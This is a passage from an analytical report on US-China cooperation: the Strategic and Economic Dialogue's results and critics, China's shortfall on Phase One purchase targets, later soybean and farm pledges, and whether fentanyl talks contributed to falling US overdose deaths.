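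### Reactors, Ebola and financial rules

According to Daniels, the United States and China worked together to convert nuclear plants from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, to low-enriched uranium, which is not suitable for them. They began in China and then moved to other countries, mostly in Africa. This is probably the most durable result the auditors described, because a converted reactor keeps running on the safer fuel even if the talks stop and relations worsen.

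American and Chinese health officials had worked together since the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, before the forum began, and later cooperated on avian flu. At one point the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had up to ten of its own staff in Beijing and perhaps 50 local employees. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the Americans contributed technical expertise, while the Chinese provided resources and set up containment centers. Daniels considered the earlier groundwork essential to this joint response. That is plausible, but much of that work dated from before 2009, so only part of the credit belongs to the forum.

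American law hindered some of this work. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 prohibited the US aid agency from cooperating with countries in a "global communist conspiracy". Jasper had heard of joint health trainings in Africa where the Americans had to make the Chinese officials leave the room before teaching could begin.

After the Ebola epidemic, the two governments agreed in 2016 to support a new disease-control center for Africa. The United States pulled out at the beginning of the Trump administration because it was worried about what China would do with Africans' health data. China broke ground on the center without American involvement. The worry may have been reasonable, but American officials could have raised it before they agreed to the project, so this counts as an American failure to deliver.

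On finance, Jasper pointed to over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two firms make directly with each other, for example to guard against a change in interest rates. Because these trades do not go through an exchange, regulators in 2008 could not easily see which banks would lose money if another bank failed. Jasper said that the two governments made a good number of specific commitments on derivatives and followed through. He was also surprised to find that China had published more financial data and let foreign firms offer more services in its currency. The derivatives result is less impressive because the G20, which includes both countries, had already agreed on similar reforms in 2009. The dialogue may have helped with the details, but the pressure to act came from many governments.

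The dialogue also had smaller results in security. The two countries set up a joint training program for Afghan diplomats and, after it went well, another for Afghan health workers. American officials also asked China to help mediate the conflict in South Sudan, and Daniels said China did more than they had expected. China eventually contributed more to UN peacekeeping too, which the Americans had asked for throughout the forum's life.

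### What the forum left unsettled

The economic track's longest-running failure was a bilateral investment treaty, which would have given each country's companies legal rights when they invested in the other. The two sides launched negotiations in June 2008, under the old dialogue, but put them on hold until the United States finished a new model treaty in 2012. In July 2013 China agreed to negotiate on the basis of a "negative list", meaning it would open every industry to American investors except those it named. This was a real concession, because China would have had to justify each exception.

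After that, the negotiators still failed to reach the larger goal. In July 2014 they said they intended to agree on the main articles by the end of the year, but they missed that deadline. They exchanged their first negative lists in June 2015, at their nineteenth session, and China promised a better list by early September. The Obama administration ended in January 2017 without a treaty. The United States was at least partly responsible for the delay before 2012, and the later delay had a lot to do with how many industries China wanted to keep closed.

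Steel is a more disputed case. China was producing far more than it needed, and foreign steelmakers blamed it for driving down prices. Jasper cited steel as a subject on which the forum's last rounds had produced specific commitments. But these did not settle the dispute, and in March 2018 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported steel, partly because of excess capacity around the world.

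The forum had even less effect on maritime disputes. China began building artificial islands on contested reefs in the South China Sea in late 2013 and continued through the 2014 and 2015 rounds. It had not promised the forum that it would stop, so the auditors had no broken promise to record. Lew complained publicly about the theft of trade secrets by hacking at the start of the 2015 round, but the Congressional Research Service noted that China did not appear to have made any specific commitments on the issue there. The presidents reached a separate agreement on it that September. A high rate of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of the forum's effect on the hardest subjects, because these often produced no promises.

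### The four criticisms

Daniels sorted complaints about the forum into four groups. In one, critics say the forum was not a real dialogue because Chinese negotiators arrived with fixed instructions and could not make decisions during the talks. A 2013 CSIS report concluded that ceremony was overwhelming substance. Jean-Marc Blanchard and Maya Horin urged both governments to rethink the format "before it loses all value", in an article on The Diplomat's *Strategic Security Dialogue* page.

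The defenders reply that the critics are looking at only two days of the year. Nathan Sheets, a Treasury under secretary, called the forum "not an event, but rather a mechanism" that ran on daily contacts between officials. Daniels gave the example of talks on increasing air traffic between the two countries, where the Americans arrived with a theory about what was holding the Chinese back and learned that the Chinese saw the obstacles quite differently. The Americans kept their request, but they could now test how serious the real obstacles were and look for ways around them. Officials who had met through the forum also knew whom to call in an unexpected crisis.

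This reply is good, but it concedes most of what critics said about the annual meeting. The Americans were also partly responsible for the problem. CSIS argued that pressure to announce something at every round distracted both sides from long-term strategy. It is hard to talk frankly about the next twenty years while staff are arguing over a list of 127 results. Thornton said that Chinese officials would have preferred to discuss long-term goals and let their staffs fill in the details.

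The forum is hardest to defend against the complaint that it was too broad. Thornton defended its breadth by arguing that China would figure in every major issue a cabinet secretary had to deal with, and that the forum's prestige opened doors in Beijing. But the auditors largely agreed with the critics. One official told them that if the United States prioritizes everything, it prioritizes nothing. Daniels recommended regular reviews to close dialogues that were no longer productive. She also wanted the governments to list statements of principle separately from new projects and signed agreements, because readers should not expect the same progress from each. The fact sheets had given every item equal weight, so readers could not easily tell a major agreement from a plan for further talks.

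The complaint that China only promised what it was going to do anyway is harder to judge. It is weak for results that China could not have produced alone, such as a direct link to an American military center or a joint training program for Afghan diplomats. A separate objection is that the two governments might have arranged these things without an annual cabinet meeting.

The argument is much stronger for China's domestic reforms. China promised to raise domestic consumption, which Jasper said rose by about six percentage points. China also promised to speed up its reform of monopolies, but its anti-monopoly law took effect in 2008, before the forum existed, and it created a regulator with stronger powers after the forum had ended. Thornton credited American pressure for much of China's progress on intellectual property, but expected that progress to continue as Chinese companies invented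 more. China had domestic reasons for all these changes, and the forum may have done little more than encourage them.

The same is true of some American promises. The United States committed to making its public finances sustainable, and Jasper counted health care reform toward that commitment. But Congress passed the reform in 2010 for domestic reasons, so the dialogue had little or no effect on it.

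Jasper said the researchers had to take the joint statements at face value and could not tell which dialogue had produced a given result, which he thought was "a little bit irrelevant" because they wanted to know whether dialogue has an impact at all. But officials had told the researchers that the State and Treasury Departments tended to take credit for results that did not depend on the forum. This matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to create a new forum, because a result that a small working group would have produced does not justify flying in 400 officials.

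The auditors had no control case, such as similar subjects that the two governments left out of the forum. The order of events can partly make up for this. The satellite link appeared five months after a round that had discussed the problem, and the Americans had been stuck with slower methods for years, so the forum probably helped. There is no comparable evidence linking the forum to the rise in Chinese consumption, which took years and had many causes.

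The last criticism is about engagement with China as a whole. These critics argue that the United States spent decades helping to build up a dangerous rival, and that the forum was a mistake even when it worked. In Daniels's summary, they think America created "its own Frankenstein's monster". This view has become common in Washington. In *What Happened to “Engagement” with China?*, Davis (2025) reviews a book by the China scholar David Shambaugh. He describes the hope that engagement would benefit both countries as a dream that has burst, though he asks whether the policy is really dead.

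Kaiser Kuo, who hosts The China Project's podcast, gave the defenders' usual answer that they never expected China to become a liberal democracy overnight. Thornton said she wanted to revive diplomacy rather than engagement, and that the two countries' common interests still far outweighed their conflicts. Jasper challenged the critics to explain how military pressure would get China to protect patents and copyrights.

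Jasper's challenge does not really answer the objection. A critic could agree that the forum improved intellectual property protection and still believe that it did more harm than good by making China stronger. The audit cannot settle this because, as Kuo acknowledged, it records only the benefits. Thornton's account even supports the critics a little, since she said that in many of the talks Americans explained what they had learned to Chinese officials who were building new institutions. Still, the criticism applies much better to some results than to others. Advice on financial regulation may well have made China a stronger competitor, but it is hard to see how the United States lost anything when an African reactor stopped using weapons-grade uranium.

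## What trade statistics show about the Phase One agreement

The trade commission and the Strategic and Economic Dialogue almost never set a figure for how much China would buy. The Phase One agreement, which President Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed on January 15, 2020, set dollar figures for 2020 and 2021. Anyone could check those figures against published trade statistics.

The agreement came out of a tariff war rather than a standing dialogue. From 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of imports from China, and China responded with tariffs on $110 billion of trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Under Phase One the United States cut one set of tariffs from 15 to 7.5 percent and shelved another it had planned, but kept most of the rest.

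### What the two governments signed

China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American farm goods, energy, manufactures and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought by staying at its 2017 level. Most of the other chapters were about Chinese rules:

- On intellectual property, China had to publish an action plan and regular data on enforcement. In trade-secret cases, the burden of proof would shift to the accused company once the owner produced certain evidence, for example that the company had had a chance to obtain the secret.
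- China could not pressure foreign companies, formally or informally, to hand over technology. It had already promised something similar four times between 2010 and 2014.
- On farm trade, China agreed to remove various barriers to American products and to decide on applications for genetically engineered crops within 24 months.
- In finance, China agreed to loosen limits on foreign ownership, which it had largely announced the summer before, as CSIS's *What's Inside the U.S.-China Phase One Deal?* pointed out.

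The United States promised much less than China. In many places it only affirmed that its existing rules met the standard. The agreement left Chinese subsidies, one of the main American complaints, to a second phase that never came.

A government with a complaint takes it first to an office that each side set up for the purpose, then to deputy ministers, and finally to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they cannot settle it within 90 days, the complaining government may suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure, such as a tariff. The other government may not retaliate but can leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. No outside arbitrator is involved, so each government decides for itself whether the other has violated the agreement.

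### How 57 percent can mean nothing extra

Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics tracked the purchases from the start and published the final count in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022). In 2017 China bought about $151 billion of the goods and services that the agreement covered, which would come to $302.4 billion over two years. China promised to buy $200 billion more than that, so the target was $502.4 billion, with $227.9 billion due in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021.

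China bought $288.8 billion, which was 57 percent of the target and $13.6 billion less than if its purchases had stayed at the 2017 level.

The percentage of the target that China met is misleading because most of the target was trade that already existed. If China had kept its purchases flat, it would still have met 60 percent. USTR counts differently, and its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (Federal Register, 2025) puts the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion. That shortfall also exceeds the $200 billion in extra purchases China promised, so on either count China made none of them.

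Results varied widely by sector. The table's third and fifth columns are estimates based on Bown's rounded figures for each sector's share of 2017 exports.

| Sector | Extra purchases promised | Score if purchases had stayed at 2017 levels | Actual score | Purchases compared with 2017 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | $32 billion | 57% | 83% | About $19 billion higher |
| Energy | $52.4 billion | 22% | 37% | About $10 billion higher |
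| Manufactures | $77.7 billion | 63% | 59% | About $9 billion lower |
| Services | $37.9 billion | 75% | 52% | About $34 billion lower |
| Total | $200 billion | 60% | 57% | $13.6 billion lower |

Energy has the lowest score in the table, even though China bought considerably more American energy than before. Services have a higher score than energy, but their sales fell sharply. China bought roughly $29 billion more in farm goods and energy over the two years, but its purchases of services and manufactures fell by a larger combined amount.

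### Why the purchases fell short

Bown called the targets unrealistic within a week of the signing, before the pandemic could have affected the result. In *Unappreciated hazards of the US-China phase one deal* (2020), he calculated that American exports of the covered products would have to grow by 18 percent a year from 2017 to 2021. US exports to China had grown by 21 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, but China's economy was then expanding by more than 10 percent annually. By 2019 the tariff war had also pushed exports about $20 billion below their 2017 level, so the promised two-year increase of $200 billion over 2017 levels required an increase of $240 billion over 2019 levels.

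Some of the targets may have been more than US exporters could supply. CSIS put the farm target at $40 billion a year, when US farm exports to China had peaked at $29 billion. According to a Bloomberg report that Bown cites, the US energy industry told the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to meet the energy target. If that report is right, the administration signed the agreement despite having reason to believe that exporters could not meet that target.

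The pandemic is a reasonable explanation for the shortfall in services. Travel had made up more than half of American services exports to China, and it fell by 90 percent in 2020. But even if services had met their target, total purchases would have reached only about 72 percent of the commitment.

The pandemic is a much weaker excuse for the shortfall in goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose by 31 percent in 2021, so Chinese buyers had money to spend. China's progress toward the target also hardly changed as the pandemic went on. Its purchases were at 54 percent of the prorated target in June 2020, 59 percent at the end of that year and 57 percent at the end of 2021.

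Aircraft sales reached 18 percent of their target. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, regulators grounded the model from March 2019 until late 2020, and Boeing stopped production for a time. China did not cause any of this, but its regulators did not tell airlines how to return the plane to service in China until December 2021, and the Biden administration complained that Chinese policy was holding back new orders.

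Tariffs were a more general problem. When the two governments signed, China's retaliatory tariffs still covered 57 percent of American exports to China, and the chapter on purchases does not mention tariffs. China let importers apply for waivers, which helped soybean farmers but could not bring back the car trade. Tesla and BMW had responded to the tariffs in 2018 by moving production for Chinese customers out of the United States, and car exports did not recover after China lifted its extra tariff on cars in early 2019. American car exports reached 39 percent of their target.

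Bown also estimated what would have happened with neither a tariff war nor an agreement. He assumed that American goods exports to China would have grown as fast as China's imports of the same products from the world, and that services exports would have grown as fast as American services exports everywhere. On those assumptions, China would have bought about $65 billion more over the two years than it did. Its purchases would still have reached only about 70 percent of the target, which suggests that the target was the largest problem.

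China's unwillingness to buy is harder to measure, because a government that does not want to buy looks the same in trade statistics as importers who found a better price elsewhere. Josh Gackle of the American Soybean Association testified that Chinese importers choose American soybeans when they are cheaper than South American ones, and that the target would have forced importers to buy at a loss or drive up the price (transcript, USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025)). But the Congressional Research Service partly attributes the shortfall to China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy. China also bought more American coal after it began to punish Australia for seeking an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, so Beijing could redirect purchases when it wanted to. It could probably have bought more, but not enough to close a gap of over $200 billion.

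### What a dollar target distorts

The target had a great advantage: nobody had to rely on either government's word to know whether China was meeting it. By the middle of 2020, outsiders could see that China was far behind. By contrast, when China promised to put licensed software in its provincial offices, USTR gave two different answers on whether China had done so.

But the target also rewarded price increases, because it was set in dollars. American export prices rose 16 percent between December 2019 and October 2021, so China could have moved closer to the target without buying more goods.

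The purchase target also left out products that had made up 27 percent of American goods exports to China in 2017, and those exports did even worse than the ones it covered. The target didn't account for other countries' lost sales either. China's extra purchases of American coal counted in full toward it, but Bown told The Diplomat in 2022 that they came partly at Australia's expense, and that such shifts made it harder for Washington to get its allies to work together on Chinese subsidies.

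The purchase commitments contradicted the US goal of getting China to rely more on markets, because a government can guarantee a purchase total only by telling companies what to buy. Bown thought the agreement may have shifted buying from private to state-owned companies by leaving China's tariffs in place.

### The other chapters

China did better, at least at first, on the parts of the agreement that had no purchase target. Bown noted in early 2022 that relatively few complaints about these parts had become public. China removed some barriers to American farm products, and US red meat exports to China passed $3.5 billion in 2022, according to the US Meat Export Federation's *China Not Standing By Phase One Commitments* (2025). A pig disease had also raised Chinese demand for pork from every supplier, so the new rules explain only part of the increase.

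China also licensed a few American financial firms. It had promised only to review applications from Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and it still required foreign card companies to work through joint ventures.

Some of the gains did not last. China renewed permits for hundreds of American beef plants in May 2026, but shipments barely recovered, partly because American beef had become expensive and Chinese demand was weak.

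The clearest failure is on genetically engineered crops. Sam Crowell of the American Seed Trade Association testified at USTR's hearing that China took an average of 69 months to approve one, against the promised maximum of 24, and that two products had waited at least nine years. The association's members want faster approvals, but application and approval dates are hard to exaggerate. China had made vaguer promises on the same subject in 2015 and 2016. The Phase One promise specifies a number of months, which makes it much easier to show that China has not kept it.

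Compliance on intellectual property is harder to measure. In April 2025, USTR concluded that China had "failed to implement or only partially implemented a number of its commitments" in this area, according to the National Law Review (2025). That wording doesn't specify how many, but it implies that China carried out at least some of the rest. USTR still complained in its 2026 report on intellectual property that Chinese courts were weak on trade secrets, the National Law Review also reported.

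### An enforcement procedure that neither side used to the end

Neither government has imposed a tariff under the agreement's own procedure. President Biden instead treated the shortfall as a reason to keep the tariffs he had inherited. He said in January 2022 that he would like to lift some of them if China met more of its commitments, "but we're not there yet".

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump told USTR to review China's compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). On October 24, USTR opened a formal investigation under Section 301, the law it had used to start the tariff war. It cited five years of "engagement" with China over the problems, but no appeal under the agreement's procedure. Using Section 301 leaves the United States less protected from retaliation, because China's promise not to retaliate covers only measures taken through that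 procedure.

American exporters disagreed about the investigation. At the hearing in December 2025, ethanol producers supported it because they had invested in new capacity expecting Chinese purchases. The soybean association had "strong reservations" because it feared disrupting the ongoing talks. Greer said in February 2026 that he would continue the investigation, but in late May the Congressional Research Service still described the outcome as open.

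China's commerce ministry replied that China had fully carried out its commitments despite the pandemic and a global recession, and that Washington had violated the spirit of the agreement with export controls and limits on investment (Wang (2026), in *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). The claim of full compliance is wrong on purchases. The complaint about export controls describes American policy better than it explains the shortfall. Bown found that American sales of chips and chipmaking equipment rose in 2020 and 2021, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling before the controls could cut them off.

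### Soybeans and the $17 billion pledge

In October 2025 China made a new, much narrower promise to buy 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tons in each of the next three years. Even these terms were not entirely clear, because American officials later suggested that the first deadline was not actually the end of 2025.

The United States shipped nearly 25 million tons of soybeans to China in the 2023–24 season, so the yearly target is about normal. China stopped buying them during the renewed tariff conflict and imported none in September 2025. The pledge therefore mostly restores trade that the conflict had interrupted.

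Whether China is on course to meet its 2026 soybean target depends on how purchases are counted. *US Soybean Shipments Rise as China Reports Higher Imports* (Good, 2026), a farm-trade newsletter, reports that Chinese customs recorded 11.06 million tons of American soybeans from January to September, 34 percent less than a year earlier. The Russian news agency Prime (2026) put October's imports at only $89.9 million, or less than 0.2 million tons at the year's average price. Measured by customs-recorded imports, China had received about 45 percent of the target by the end of October.

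Soybeans take weeks to cross the Pacific, so arrivals lag behind purchases. Chinese buyers had already signed contracts for 8.2 million tons of the new harvest by October 29. The US government considers this a success and has concluded that China is keeping its soybean pledge, according to *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* (Good, 2026). Counting contracts is reasonable as long as the same soybeans aren't counted again when they arrive. Some of those that arrived in early 2026 were probably bought toward the 2025 target.

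In May 2026, the White House announced a larger pledge by China to buy $17 billion a year of other American farm goods through 2028, with a reduced amount for 2026. China bought $7.2 billion of these goods from January to September, the lowest figure for those months since 2019, according to a Reuters analysis of customs data reported in KXEL's *Chinese buying of U.S. farm goods remains weak* (2026).

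It is not clear what China promised, so what looks like another broken promise may not be one. Beijing's public statement gave no figure, and its commerce ministry spoke only of a "guiding" target for farm trade in both directions, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). The White House has not explained when the commitment takes effect. If it took effect with the announcement in mid-May, China's prorated target for 2026 would be a little under $11 billion. If it takes effect only when China's planned tariff cuts do, China may not have to buy anything yet.

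China said in early November that further farm purchases depend on carrying out the tariff cuts the two governments agreed to in September. By mid-November those cuts were still pending, and it was unclear which products the $17 billion pledge covered (Good 2026, *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful*). Bown could score Phase One because both governments had signed a text with a list of products and a baseline year. Customs data cannot show whether China has kept a pledge that has no product list or baseline year.

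## What drug and mortality data show about fentanyl cooperation

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anesthetic, and a few milligrams can kill. Illegal laboratories make it from chemicals called precursors, many of which also have legal uses.

Governments schedule a drug by adding it to a list of substances that nobody may make or sell without permission. Chemists can get around a list of individual drugs by slightly altering a listed molecule. By April 2026 the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the UN drug treaties, had counted 183 fentanyl-related substances with no known legitimate use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Class-wide scheduling covers a whole family of related drugs, including versions nobody has made yet.

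The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts American overdose deaths every month, so drug cooperation has a clearer measure of success than most of the other dialogues. But working out what the talks contributed to a fall in deaths is much harder than checking whether China had bought enough American aircraft.

### The 2019 ban and the move to Mexico

In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from shipments into the country came from China. Trump raised the problem with Xi over dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018, the same evening they agreed to a tariff truce. Xi promised to control fentanyl drugs as a class, and the ban took effect on May 1, 2019.

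China imposed the promised ban within five months. The State Department reported in 2025 that American officials had detected "almost no fentanyl or fentanyl analogues" arriving directly from China since the ban.

Despite the ban, US deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to 77,695 in the twelve months to June 2023. Mexican criminal groups bought precursors from Chinese companies, made the fentanyl themselves and smuggled it across the border. The ban did not keep fentanyl out of the United States, though even more people might have died without it.

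A similar pattern followed China's 2017 ban on carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl. Overdose deaths dipped slightly in 2018 and climbed again in 2019, according to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*.

### Sanctions on a police laboratory

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science. The department accused the institute of complicity in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Chinese officials complained that the sanctions also affected the national narcotics laboratory and made it harder to identify fentanyl drugs. They asked how the United States could punish China's police and still expect their help.

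The complaint was partly fair, because the ministry was the Americans' main partner against drugs and a laboratory needs equipment. But China did not need the laboratory to warn its chemical companies or take down their online advertisements, and it did both once cooperation resumed. The sanctions are a better explanation for China's reduced willingness to help than for any inability to do so.

China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022 as part of its response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The suspension lasted until the leaders' summit of November 2023. Deaths from synthetic opioids peaked during the suspension and began to fall in the middle of 2023. The formal channel was still closed then, so its meetings cannot have started the decline.

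### The working group and the precursors

At the summit the two governments agreed to resume cooperation, and the United States lifted its sanctions on the forensic institute. A new Counternarcotics Working Group first met in Beijing in January 2024. China warned chemical companies against supplying drug makers, removed advertisements for precursors and shut down several online marketplaces. It scheduled three fentanyl precursors in September 2024, and in June 2025 it finished scheduling the seven that the UN had put under international control.

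China already had a treaty obligation to control all seven precursors, so the talks could only have changed the timing. Some evidence suggests they did. China took about 30 months to control the three precursors the UN listed in March 2022, and the channel was closed for half of that time. It took about 16 months to control the last two, which the UN listed in March 2024. The talks may have brought the controls forward by about a year, but this estimate rests on only two cases, and American tariffs were also in force by 2025.

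The United States was inconsistent too. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, just as cooperation was recovering. It gave no public explanation, though its head reportedly told staff the agency had to make better use of limited resources.

Nearly every measure of the American fentanyl market fell in 2024. The table combines DEA seizure figures from Daily Fly's *DEA says fentanyl purity dropping amid pressure campaign*, DEA purity tests, and CDC death counts from *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. The 2023 seizure figures are estimates based on the reported percentage changes.

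| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl seized by the DEA | About 30,900 pounds | 21,936 pounds | −29% |
| Fake pills seized by the DEA | About 80 million | 61.1 million | −24% |
| Average purity of fentanyl powder | 19.7% | 11.3% | −43% |
| Opioid deaths | 79,002 | 53,772 | −32% |

A fall in seizures can mean there is less fentanyl or the police are finding less of it. The purity figures make the first explanation more likely, and the DEA reported that many fentanyl cooks in Mexico were struggling to obtain key precursors. It also reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad. But DEA (2025) warned that weaker fentanyl was not necessarily safer, because dealers were increasingly mixing it with animal tranquilizers and other synthetic opioids.

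### The fentanyl tariffs

In February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods and accused Beijing of failing to stop precursor suppliers and money launderers. He doubled the tariff in March. This linked the drug dispute to trade on a very large scale, since importers paid the tariff even on unrelated goods such as toys and furniture. China retaliated with tariffs on American farm goods and later argued that the US tariffs had "dealt a heavy blow" to drug cooperation.

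The two presidents made a deal in South Korea that autumn. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "halt the flow of precursors" into the United States. The detailed terms were narrower, requiring China to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and strictly control exports of certain others to all destinations.

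Both governments acted quickly in November 2025. China placed export controls on 13 precursors bound for the United States, Mexico or Canada, the first time it had controlled exports to North America in this way. The United States cut the fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 percent on November 10. But in March 2026, US intelligence agencies still named China and India as the main sources of fentanyl precursors.

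The Supreme Court struck down the remaining tariff on February 20, 2026, holding that the emergency-powers law Trump had used does not allow a president to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The government had to refund importers. Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world, under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days (Wiseman, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, 2026).

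In late November 2026, a week after another meeting between Trump and Xi, the administration proposed raising duties on China and 13 other economies by 15 to 20 percent (The Star, *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). These Section 301 duties could still pressure Beijing, but they do not replace a tariff that Washington could offer to cut in return for action on drugs.

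### The case for a supply shock

The best-known explanation for the fall in deaths appeared in *Science* in January 2026. Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and four colleagues argued that the United States and Canada had experienced a sudden shortage of fentanyl, and that events in China might have caused it.

*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes the researchers' evidence. The purity of the powder that police seized fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute their product rather than raise the price. Fentanyl seizures in a national database of laboratory reports fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. The researchers also checked Reddit posts by hand and found that complaints of a fentanyl "drought" surged from July 2023.

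The argument that the fentanyl shortage originated in China relies on evidence from Canada. Canadian traffickers mostly import precursors and make fentanyl domestically, while most of the American supply comes from laboratories in Mexico. A cartel feud or stricter policing at the Mexican border should therefore not have caused a shortage in Canada, but opioid deaths there also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023.

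The researchers wrote only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Axios quoted that phrase under a much more confident headline, *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026).

They had good reason to be cautious, because users were already complaining of a shortage four months before the summit, and China did not schedule the first new precursors until September 2024. Beijing may have quietly tightened enforcement before the summit. In June 2023 American prosecutors also charged four Chinese chemical companies over fentanyl precursors, which may have frightened other sellers. But nobody has shown that either started the shortage.

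### A test by region

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) challenged the supply-shock account by comparing the DEA's national purity figures, read off a DEA graph, with fentanyl death rates in four regions. By that reading, purity kept rising until September 2023, after national deaths had begun to fall.

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
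|---|---|---|
| National purity of fentanyl powder | Rose from 12.8% to 25.8% | Fell from 24.7% to 11.2% |
| Death rate, Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Death rate, Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| Death rate, South | −15% | −47% |
| Death rate, West | +9% | −44% |

In the first period, when purity was rising, deaths fell in three of the four regions. They should have risen in all four if purity were driving them. Dasgupta and colleagues then removed the longer trends and tested whether unexpected monthly changes in purity were associated with unexpected changes in deaths. For the period of rising purity, they found a modest association only in the West, and it could have been due to chance.

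They also compared deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which can directly cause an overdose. The correlations were 0.63 for inflation and −0.73 for sentiment, both stronger than the 0.37 that the *Science* researchers reported for purity. Many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, so a correlation between two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Another flaw in the purity figures is that some of the apparent rise and fall may come from a change in the samples tested. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated its testing on wholesale seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

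These criticisms weaken the purity figures more than the idea of a shortage. The study of people entering methadone treatment found falling fentanyl concentrations in their urine, which does not depend on which drugs the police seized. In the second period, deaths also fell by nearly the same percentage in all four regions, as a national cause would produce. The regional tests covered only 15 and 12 months, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

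Dasgupta and colleagues did find a weak association between purity and deaths in the national data. Each additional percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more deaths per 100,000 people a month. At that rate, the drop in purity from October 2023 to September 2024 would account for a little under half of the fall in deaths. The researchers do not consider this estimate reliable, because their model had not fully removed the underlying trends, but it gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be.

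### Other reasons for fewer deaths

Fentanyl deaths in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin began to fall in 2021 and 2022, according to Dasgupta's research as reported by NPR (2026). A shortage that began in 2023 cannot explain why deaths started to fall before then.

A shrinking number of users might explain the fall in overdose deaths. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid addiction fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. Doctors were also writing fewer opioid prescriptions, so fewer people were starting on the drugs. One model published in 2022 predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023. This counts in the model's favor because the researchers made the forecast before they could fit it to the result.

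Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study the long-term growth of overdose deaths, suggest that the pandemic may have contributed to the fall in deaths by hastening the deaths of many of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of drug prohibition, reported their argument and noted that they do not rule out a supply shock.

Czopek (2026) reviewed possible causes of the fall in deaths for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that addiction treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, had become easier to get. Some users also switched from injecting to smoking. These changes probably saved lives, but they spread gradually, so they don't easily explain why deaths almost halved in every region within a year. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that many gradual improvements together could work faster than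 any one alone.

EMS1 reported that Reuter doubts demand fell much, because the price of fentanyl has not gone down. The purity data strengthen his argument. If a bag costs the same but contains half as much fentanyl, the price per gram of fentanyl has doubled, whereas a fall in demand would have lowered it.

A comparison with cocaine also suggests that something specific to opioids contributed to the decline in deaths. Opioid deaths fell 3.2 times faster than cocaine deaths, according to the Buehler Center for Health Policy & Economics (2026) at Northwestern University. A general recovery from the pandemic should have reduced both. Many people who die after taking cocaine have also taken fentanyl, so the fentanyl shortage may explain part of the decline in cocaine deaths too.

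Events in Mexico could have reduced the American supply. One faction of the Sinaloa cartel announced a ban on fentanyl production in 2023, and a war between the cartel's factions broke out in September 2024. Neither explains the decline in Canada. But the Canadian and American declines are less alike than they appear in the national totals. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while fentanyl purity stayed high into early 2024.

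A shortage probably explains much of why deaths fell so fast after mid-2023, and Chinese controls probably contributed to the shortage. The restored talks more likely prolonged it than started it. Traffickers usually find new suppliers, and the *Science* researchers could not explain why traffickers had not done so this time, according to the Partnership to End Addiction. One plausible reason is that China repeatedly added to its controls in 2024 and 2025.

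Even a small contribution from the talks would matter. Synthetic opioids killed about 40,000 fewer people in 2025 than in the worst twelve months. Suppose that the shortage caused half of this decline, that Chinese actions caused half of the shortage, and that one-tenth of those actions would not have happened without the talks. The talks would then have prevented about 1,000 deaths that year. Nobody knows the true fractions, and the last could be zero, but a working group costs very little compared with the possible benefit.

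### What moved Beijing

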